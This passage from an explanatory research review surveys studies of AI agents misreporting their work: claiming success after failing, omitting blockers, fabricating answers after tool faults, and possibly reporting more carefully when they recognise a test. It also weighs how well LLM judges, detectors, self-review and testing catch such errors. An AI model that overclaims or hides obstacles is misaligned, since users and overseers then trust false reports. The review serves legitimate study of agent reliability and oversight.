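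Yang and colleagues also measured the work needed to fix the problem in 286 of the challenged cases. On average, the user sent 4.3 further messages and the agent spent 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. A few long cases raise those averages, and the medians are three messages and 5.6 minutes. The times exclude the user's reading, thinking and testing, so they leave out much of the human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, although some of them were probably annoyed by the broken software rather than the agent's report.

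### Claiming success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the results of their work instead of with their actions. It covers 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench, 1,730 of which the benchmark's grader marked as failed. A program searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that announce success, such as "all set", and for phrases that admit failure. It labelled a run a "false success" if the message announced success without admitting failure.

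False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani's measure of false success includes both overclaims, in which the agent misreports what it did, and honest mistakes about whether it did the right thing. An agent that cancels the wrong booking can truthfully report that the cancellation went through, but Advani's program would give that run the same label as one in which the agent claimed a cancellation and had cancelled nothing.

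In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can operate the phone and see whether the fault is gone, which may make a false claim of success hard to maintain. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because it is based on a single type of task with 15 false successes.

The highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated apps for shopping, email and payments. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. They ran on older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded "success", because their status didn't show whether a run had succeeded.

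### Can another model spot a false report?

Advani tested whether a second model could read an agent's trajectory and flag false reports of success, using five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. Asked the same question with that message left in, the same model scored 0.58. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, did not raise its score above 0.64.

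The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence. Among the failed runs Advani compared, they were more likely to judge the task complete if the agent claimed success than if it reported failure. Using such a judge to score agents in training could therefore reward overclaiming.

A much simpler program, which used statistics on words and word pairs learned from labelled runs, did better than the judges, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a person reviewed only the tenth of runs it rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would still be false alarms, and the program's score fell to about 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, so it had learned patterns specific to one setting more than general signs of a false report.

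Yang and colleagues got far better results from a language model. Their FaithDetector uses the newer GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record of the work that preceded it, picks out each claim that can be checked against the record, and looks for the kinds of discrepancy in their taxonomy. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had annotated.

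| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (detection rate) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (error-signal precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unflagged claims that were faithful (pass reliability) | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| Macro-F1, an average score over both kinds of claim | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Judging by these figures, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so a developer who believed every claim would be right about 80% of the time. Believing only the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag would raise that to nearly 97%.

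Differences in both the model and the question probably explain the gap between these results and Advani's. Even the simple request did fairly well when given to a much newer model than any of Advani's judges. It is also easier to check whether the record supports a particular claim than to decide whether a whole task succeeded, which the record may not show. FaithDetector could not catch a mistake that left no trace in the trajectory.

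The detector's scores may be somewhat too high, because the same researchers wrote the taxonomy, annotated the reports and built the detector, so it may share errors with the answers they scored it against. It can also be too strict. In one case it flagged the claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, even though that command normally creates it.

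### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from 23% to 80%, but they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as a false report | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim of a full review, or an undisclosed gap | Reviews with an untouched file | 80.4% |
| Advani, airline and retail | A closing message that announces success | Failed runs | 45–48% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim that the record contradicts or can't support | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
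| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that the developer objected to | All episodes with an objection | 22.6% |

These rates are considerably lower when measured as a share of all runs or sessions. False successes made up only about 10% of all airline and retail runs, because most of those runs succeeded. OverclaimBench's rate falls from 80.4% to 55% when counted the same way. Tang and colleagues' 22.6% amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one, and fewer did if some sessions had several.

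The figures also depend on what each study counts. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if any claim in it fails, including a claim about the cause of a bug, so longer reports have more chances to fail. OverclaimBench measures only coverage, but its designers made the tasks tempting to leave unfinished. Tang and colleagues' figure leaves out every false report that a developer believed, and those are likely to do the most damage.

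Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of objections between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is thin evidence that agents are becoming less truthful about their work. Objections of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so the share could rise without any increase in false reports. Command-line sessions, where misreporting made up more of the objections, also became a larger part of the data. The growth was not statistically significant within command-line sessions alone or code-editor sessions alone.

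### What the companies report about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities and safety test results. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which supports the suggestion that delegating agents often don't know what went unread. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

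The newest evidence concerns omissions more than false claims. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". A user who receives an analysis of sales figures needs to know that the agent never found the file for March, even if every number in the analysis is right.

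Results from a company's own tests may also differ from what users see. Extracts from the same system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it otherwise would. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. If so, the models can often report obstacles when instructed to, and users who want to hear about obstacles have reason to request this explicitly.

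## Does rereading its own work help an agent find mistakes?

An agent that truthfully says it reviewed its work may only have reread it. Instructions such as "double-check your answer" often require nothing more. When a model revises its work based only on rereading it, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

Rereading helps on tasks where the model can easily test an answer against stated conditions. On other tasks, it usually improves results only slightly and sometimes makes them worse. Models that reviewed their own code on hard programming tasks could barely tell working code from broken code.

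### The early results

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, up to four times. This raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, with large gains in tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing an engaging chat reply. In school mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its own math solutions, although only about 75% were right, so it objected to at most about a quarter of the wrong ones.

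In *Reflexion* by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an agent that failed a task wrote a note on what had gone wrong and tried again with the note in its memory. Its success rate rose by 20 points on questions that require combining several documents. However, the program gave the agent feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was right.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about common sense. When the program used the answer key to stop revisions as soon as the answer was right, the score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round of review cut the score to 38.1%. Without the answer key, GPT-4 also fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds, and every model they tested scored lower after two rounds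 than before review, on every set of questions.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of the *Self-Refine* gains to the wording of the prompts. The task was to write text using a long list of given concepts, and the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full explanation in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

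Asking GPT-3.5 for more answers worked better than asking it to review its work. One version's score on mathematics questions rose from 76.7% to 82.5% when it answered each question three times and the most common answer counted as final. A slightly different version's score fell from 75.9% to 75.1% when it reviewed its answers, which also took three calls per question.

Other researchers gave the model new information to use when reviewing its work. In *CRITIC* by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), the model searched the web or ran a program before it criticised its answer. On the same kind of multi-document questions, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with the search engine and to 46.1 without it. On school mathematics, an older model gained two points when it could see its program's output and lost two when it couldn't. But on a third set of problems,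 the older model gained 20 points even without the program's output, compared with 23 with it. Self-Debugging, another 2023 method, had the model repair its code using the results of running it, although Shinn and colleagues point out that the method relied on the benchmark's own test cases.

### How a review can make work worse

In the simplest kind of review, the user or harness adds a request such as "find the problems with your answer" to the conversation. Nothing else is new, so the model reviews its answer knowing only what it knew when it wrote it. If the model wrongly believes that a function sorts from smallest to largest, it will write code based on that belief and then approve the code for the same reason. The model also rereads its own explanation, which may make a misreading of the task look reasonable.

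After rereading its answer, the model has to decide whether to keep it. A request to find problems implies that there are some, which can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed right answers to school mathematics problems to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

The net gain from a review is what it corrects minus what it spoils. If w is again the share of work that is wrong at first, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

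net gain = w × c − (1 − w) × s

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its review corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. The review corrects four answers and spoils four, so the score stays at 80, even though a wrong answer was four times as likely to be corrected as a right one was to be spoiled. If only 60 answers had been right at first, the same review would have corrected eight and spoiled three, raising the score to 65. At these rates, a review raises the score only if more than 20% of the answers are wrong to begin with. In general, the break-even share of wrong answers is s/(c + s), where c is the fraction of wrong answers the review corrects and s is the fraction of right answers it spoils.

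GPT-4's first answers to the school mathematics questions were 95.5% right, so reviewing them could raise its score by at most 4.5 points but could lower it by up to 95.5. A good model therefore needs a much more careful reviewer than a poor one does.

### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

A model might miss its own mistakes because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them, or because it treats its own text differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by varying where an error appeared. The same error, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, came either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

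Tsui's "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's success rate at correcting an error falls when the error appears to be its own rather than someone else's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models that had no special training in long reasoning. The models could evidently correct many of these errors, but often didn't when the errors seemed to be theirs. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

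However, those errors were planted, and the model would never have made many of them itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Changing the apparent author seems to help only a little with the mistakes that models really make.

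In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in an agent's reasoning, then told the agent to audit its work. In some runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the agent's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective of these forms raised the agent's rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points.

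The final answers did not change significantly, because the agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. With only 30 tasks per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. An explicit correction still matters to anyone who reads the trajectory or reuses the intermediate results. Telling one model that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help. It rejected the false claim in 3% of runs, compared with 17% when simply told to audit its reasoning.

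Where a model reviews its code can also affect its verdict. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. Ratings from a fresh conversation separated working from broken fixes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. When the model rated the fix in the same reply that contained it, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model gave broken code higher ratings. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably remove the effect. It is therefore better to ask an agent to review its code in a new conversation.

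### Do reasoning models review themselves better?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often including remarks such as "Wait", and they are better at noticing planted errors. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time, however it was labeled.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how often reasoning models correct their own answers, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. The study counted everything a model wrote after first reaching an answer as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than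 on hard ones.

The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because it includes cases where the model was already right and had nothing to correct. The method also doesn't count mistakes that a model fixes before its first answer, and much of the useful checking may happen then. The small rise in accuracy is better evidence that rereading a finished answer adds little.

Reconsidering only the doubtful answers may work better than reconsidering all of them. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose when a model was prompted to reconsider whenever its own predictions showed that it was uncertain. A net gain makes sense here because uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong, so the review has fewer right answers to spoil.

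Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest of the three models, a DeepSeek model, corrected only 17% of its errors, while the other two corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. The paper attributes this to strong models having already avoided the easy mistakes. But the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors in 500 problems, so the 17% amounts to about five corrections. With repeated rounds of reflection, a weaker Claude model corrected 61% of its errors, though that figure doesn't account for any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

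### Can an agent tell whether it has succeeded?

A user can ask an agent how likely its work is to be right, instead of asking it to revise the work, and send the doubtful cases to a person. This keeps the agent from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it only helps if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. Three models each attempted the tasks, and a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The copy could search and read the code but not run it. In one version, it gave its estimate before the work began, based on the task description and the existing code. In another, it reviewed the finished change first. In a third, it had to look for bugs in the finished change before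 giving its estimate.

The table gives the average estimate in each case, with the AUROC for telling successes from failures in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Review afterwards | Bug hunt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

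Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were 77 points too high on average before it did the work and 55 points too high after it reviewed the finished work. The low AUROC is a more serious problem than this overconfidence. A user could correct for overconfidence by subtracting the usual excess from each estimate, but that wouldn't help if the reviewer rates failures as highly as successes.

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. All three had a slightly lower AUROC after the work than before it, although the differences are well within the noise for 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewing model more confident. In one task, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the task required an exact setting name that it might get wrong. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy change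 that included a setting name, but the change failed.

Reviewers that hunted for bugs gave less inflated estimates of success. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad work. With the other two models, it fell more for failures, as it should in a useful review, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it correctly predicted that a later part of the program would drop the new field from its output.

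These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues obtained from fresh conversations, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also started fresh. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each fix in one go from files they had been given, so many of the broken fixes may have been easy to spot. The SWE-bench Pro changes averaged 107 lines over four files, and the agents that wrote them had already had the chance to remove obvious faults.

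Overconfidence also occurs outside programming. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) asked models to design mechanical parts by writing code. Without measurements of the finished part, DeepSeek V3.2 reported an average confidence of 99% but got only 36% of the parts right. When the agents could see measurements, confidence became a useful guide to success for three of the four models.

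### When is checking easier than doing the work?

A natural objection is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. People who couldn't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right, so a model should be able to catch mistakes that it couldn't avoid making.

This is true of some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of problems. One was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means testing each condition. The other columns of the table cover multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each cell shows the percentage of all answers that the review corrected,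 minus the percentage it changed from right to wrong.

| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 − 2.1 = +30.4 | 8.5 − 9.8 = −1.3 | 9.0 − 6.0 = +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 − 0.0 = +17.9 | 12.8 − 13.3 = −0.5 | 11.0 − 8.5 = +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 − 0.4 = +14.1 | 7.0 − 3.3 = +3.8 | 15.0 − 8.5 = +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 − 0.4 = +22.2 | 15.5 − 9.8 = +5.8 | 15.5 − 8.5 = +7.0 |
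| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 3.0 − 0.0 = +3.0 | 4.0 − 2.9 = +1.1 | 10.6 − 9.3 = +1.2 |

On SAT, the reviews corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones to wrong. The models gathered no outside evidence, but they could settle the question by calculation. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with spending the same effort on a fresh answer, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. But a second attempt alone would not explain why the models so rarely abandoned a right answer.

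The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are much weaker evidence that models can find their mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5's review looked more like guessing again than checking. The model got 11% of the questions right at first, then changed more than three quarters of those right answers to wrong ones during its review. Its score rose slightly only because it had so few right answers to lose, and the gain was not statistically significant.

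Within BBEH, review also tended to help more on the types of problem whose answers two other models rated as easier for a solver to verify. On problems such as recommending a film, which need little reasoning and leave little to verify, review barely helped or made results worse.

Checking is easier when the task states its conditions and the model can test each one with little work. An agent that rereads a report should therefore be able to notice that it has left out a required section or exceeded the word limit. It is much less likely to notice that a sales figure is wrong, because the report looks the same whether or not the figure came from the right file. When the agent rereads code, it can easily confirm that a function has the requested name, but to judge whether a change to four files works, it has to predict what the whole program will do.

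An agent might catch more errors by rereading its trajectory instead of the finished work, because the trajectory can contain evidence that the agent ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed such evidence and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents overlook it in general.

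Agents often recover from errors when they keep seeing the results of their actions. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operated websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's departure field. It recognised the problem on the next step and then reopened the airline's site to continue the search.

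## When an agent tests its work, how often does it find and fix a real error?

Testing gives an agent evidence that rereading can't, such as a compiler error or a wrong total. In the most direct study of this, agents' first checks exposed about 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents then fixed about half of those. When a check showed an error, the work was nearly always wrong, but when the checks passed, it was right only about half the time.

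### Ten models on 89 tasks

These figures come from Luo and colleagues, whose replay method confirmed the error in the Coq proof. They ran each of ten models three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. The models ranged from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All used the same simple harness, Terminus-2, whose basic instructions don't tell the agent to check its finished work.

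Each replay stops at the agent's first complete solution, even if it is faulty. Agents reached a complete solution in 96% of runs. Three language models locate it by identifying the exact command that completed it, rather than just the step, because agents often write a file and test it in the same step.

The same three models also judged, without seeing the official grade, whether the agent's first round of checks had exposed an error. Comparing their answer with the grade shows how often the checks were right.

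The table gives the average results and applies them to 100 first solutions, of which about 68 would be wrong.

| | Average | Out of 100 first solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a check | 99.53% | Nearly all 100 |
| Detection rate | 61.43% | Checks flagged 42 of the 68 wrong ones |
| Error-signal precision | 92.65% | 42 of the 45 flagged were wrong |
| Pass reliability | 51.52% | 29 of the 55 passed were right |
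| Repair rate | 49.36% | Agents fixed 21 of the 42 detected errors |

The counts don't reproduce every average exactly, because Luo and colleagues calculated each rate for each model and then averaged across the ten.

Of the 68 wrong solutions, 26 passed the first checks, and another 21 stayed wrong after a check exposed the error. Missed errors and failed repairs were therefore similarly common. False alarms were a much smaller problem, since the checks flagged only three of the 32 correct solutions.

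The average success rate rose from 31.93% at the first complete solution to 57.34% at the end of the run. The table accounts for only 53 right solutions (32 + 21), so agents must also have corrected some errors that their first checks missed. Adding up each model's published figures separately suggests that these later corrections raised the success rate by about seven percentage points.

### Why do stronger models detect a smaller share of their errors?

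In this study, the models that ended with the most correct solutions had some of the lowest rates of detecting their own mistakes.

| Model | Right at first | Detection rate | Pass reliability | Repair rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
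| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

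GPT-5.5's first checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.75% for Qwen3.5-9B. Across the ten models, those with higher detection rates tended to have lower final success rates (a correlation of about −0.92).

This may be because stronger models make subtler errors. Qwen3.5-9B got 88% of its first solutions wrong, and many of those may have failed the first time they ran. GPT-5.5 would have avoided most errors of that kind, leaving mistakes that a simple check doesn't reveal.

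This alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, for illustration, that every model's checks detect 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of a weak model's errors are obvious, it detects 70% of all its errors. If only 40% of a strong model's errors are obvious, it detects 50%, even though its checks are just as good.

Stronger models might also run weaker checks, at least at first. A model that is usually right may only confirm that its program starts, while a model whose programs often crash may test them more thoroughly. The published figures don't separate these explanations. A better test would have strong and weak models check the same set of wrong solutions.

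The four strongest models fixed 68–76% of the errors their checks exposed, while the five Qwen models with the lowest final scores fixed only 24–36%. This gap probably reflects a real difference in skill, because if the strong models' errors are subtler, they should if anything be harder to fix.

Luo and colleagues emphasize the 0.98 correlation between repair rates and final success rates, and they designed a training method partly to improve repair. But the share of solutions that were right at first has the same correlation with final success, judging by the figures in the table. Strong models are better at both writing and repairing solutions, so the correlation can't show that repair is what sets them apart.

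### What these figures leave out

The detection rate covers only the agent's first round of checks, up to the first attempt at a repair, so it excludes errors found only by a later, more thorough test. This seems to matter most for strong models. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 40% of the errors missed in the first checks were gone by the end of the run for GPT-5.5, and about half for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures don't show whether later tests exposed those errors or the agents removed them while improving something else.

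The measure also leaves out tests that an agent runs before it has a complete solution. A programmer who tests each function while writing it may catch most mistakes that way, leaving only the difficult ones for the final check.

Even confirming that an output file exists counts as a check, so some missed errors come from checks that had almost no chance of exposing them. Errors also count as detected when a check exposed them but the agent overlooked them, so the 61% can include errors that agents did not recognize.

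These results all depend on labels that three models gave the trajectories. On 20 sampled trajectories whose labels people had reviewed, each model's labels were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time. On the full set, all three models agreed in 85% of cases about whether the agent had checked its work and what the checks showed. Majority voting should remove some of the mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that the models share.

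The most important limitation is that Luo and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that worked the same way but ran no checks. The rise from 32% to 57% reflects everything agents did after their first complete solution, including improvements some of them would have made without running any tests.

*Done, But Still Working*, by Yang and colleagues, comes closer to such a comparison. They graded the code after every command, so they could compare each agent's final submission with the code it would have submitted if it had stopped once its tests had passed twice on the same code. For Qwen3.6-27B, stopping then would have lowered the success rate by 0.3 percentage points in one harness and 2.8 in another. Among the runs that would have stopped early, the agent later changed its code in 10% of those in the first harness and 40% of those in the second.

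Those later changes did little good on balance. For every 100 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B changed its code after that point, the changes fixed only seven or eight more runs than they broke. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's changes broke 18 more runs than they fixed for every 100, so stopping at that point would have raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

In about 30% of the runs where an agent saw its tests pass, the code failed the hidden tests. Further work after the pass rarely fixed these errors. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of earlier tests, which may have been more useful, because both versions include them.

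### What does the last test show?

*FeatureArc* (Wang and colleagues) examined the last test that agents ran before finishing each stage of a software feature. The ten agents included models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that are newer than those in Luo and colleagues' study. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

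A pass on the last test was therefore almost no evidence that the work was right. It multiplied the odds by about 1.1, compared with about 2.3 for a pass in Luo and colleagues' first round. Even for Claude Opus 5.5, the agent with the best results, the work passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages that ended on a passing test and 68.1% of those that ended on a failing one.

The tests may still have been useful earlier, when the code contained mistakes they could catch. An agent usually keeps working until its tests pass, so by the end it has fixed most of the errors those tests can expose. The remaining errors are mostly ones the tests can't expose, and nearly all the finished work passes, whether it is right or wrong.

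Errors that survive one stage tend to survive the next. Each agent built on its own earlier code, and nobody told it whether that code worked. Agents passed a stage's hidden tests 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage's, and 22.6% of the time if they had failed them. The gap was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% and 29.0%), so task difficulty explains only a small part of it.

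Agents noticed the earlier error in only 50 of the stages that followed a failure (about 5%), and repaired it in 34 of those 50. That repair rate is higher than the average in Luo and colleagues' study, but the errors that agents noticed were probably the easier ones. The agents also had a new feature to build and no particular reason to reopen old work. Even so, these results suggest that in a long project, far more old errors remain because agents don't notice them than because agents notice them but fail to fix them.

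### Do agents notice wrong results that look normal?

Agents are much better at detecting an error when a check reports it explicitly than when they have to infer it from the output. A failing test suite usually prints an explicit error, but when a check prints something like a sales total, the agent has to work out that the number is wrong.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by interfering with agents' tools. The experiment ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated tools for things such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. There were 1,920 trials in total. In some, every tool worked. In others, one call produced an explicit error because the tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed setting. In the rest, one call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value in the right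 format, such as a number that was off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

Another language model then read the tool's result and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told whether anything had gone wrong. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step of the task, and agents reacted to 91.6% of the timeouts.

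Even the 58.8% figure overstates how often the agents recognized wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. If they raised such unrelated complaints just as often in the faulty trials, they recognized about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values.

Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to recognize. A share price that is 30% too high looks like any other share price unless the agent has something to compare it with. Others were clearly wrong, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. The measure also relies on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

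Wrong values in a tool's output seldom changed what agents did to the simulated accounts and files. With a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a normal run by the same model, compared with 63.3% for pairs of normal runs. The corruption affected only what the tool displayed, so the damage was mostly in what the agent told the user.

Agents are also less likely to state a wrong or unsupported answer as fact when they get an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four models on tasks with files, databases and web services. Overall, 17.3% of these runs ended with such an answer. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data, and 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with a refused file, the agent admitted that it had no answer.

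In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up without realising that the rest were missing, and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The right answer was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication, although the agent didn't invent a test result.

To check that the content of the tool result was responsible, they varied only that content. The same tool call failed at the same point, and returned either misleading partial data, an empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did almost as badly with the message (33%) as with partial data (37%).

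It is less clear whether reasoning helps agents notice faults. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, and the reasoning models reported 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. These results may be compatible, because a reasoning model could notice a fault while reasoning privately and act on it without reporting it. Kraishan's reasoning models did change their next action more often than the ordinary ones, but they recovered no more often.

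These experiments also suggest that agents in Luo and colleagues' study may have failed to repair some errors because they never noticed them in the output. Teaching agents to write better repairs would not help with those errors.

### What happens after an error?

Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, analysed 3,977 runs by eight programming agents from 2024 and early 2025. Agents solved the task about as often in runs that hit at least one Python error along the way (54.6%) as in runs that hit none (54.4%). With more than 20 errors, the success rate fell to 22.6%, though hard tasks probably account for much of the drop, since they cause more errors and more failures.

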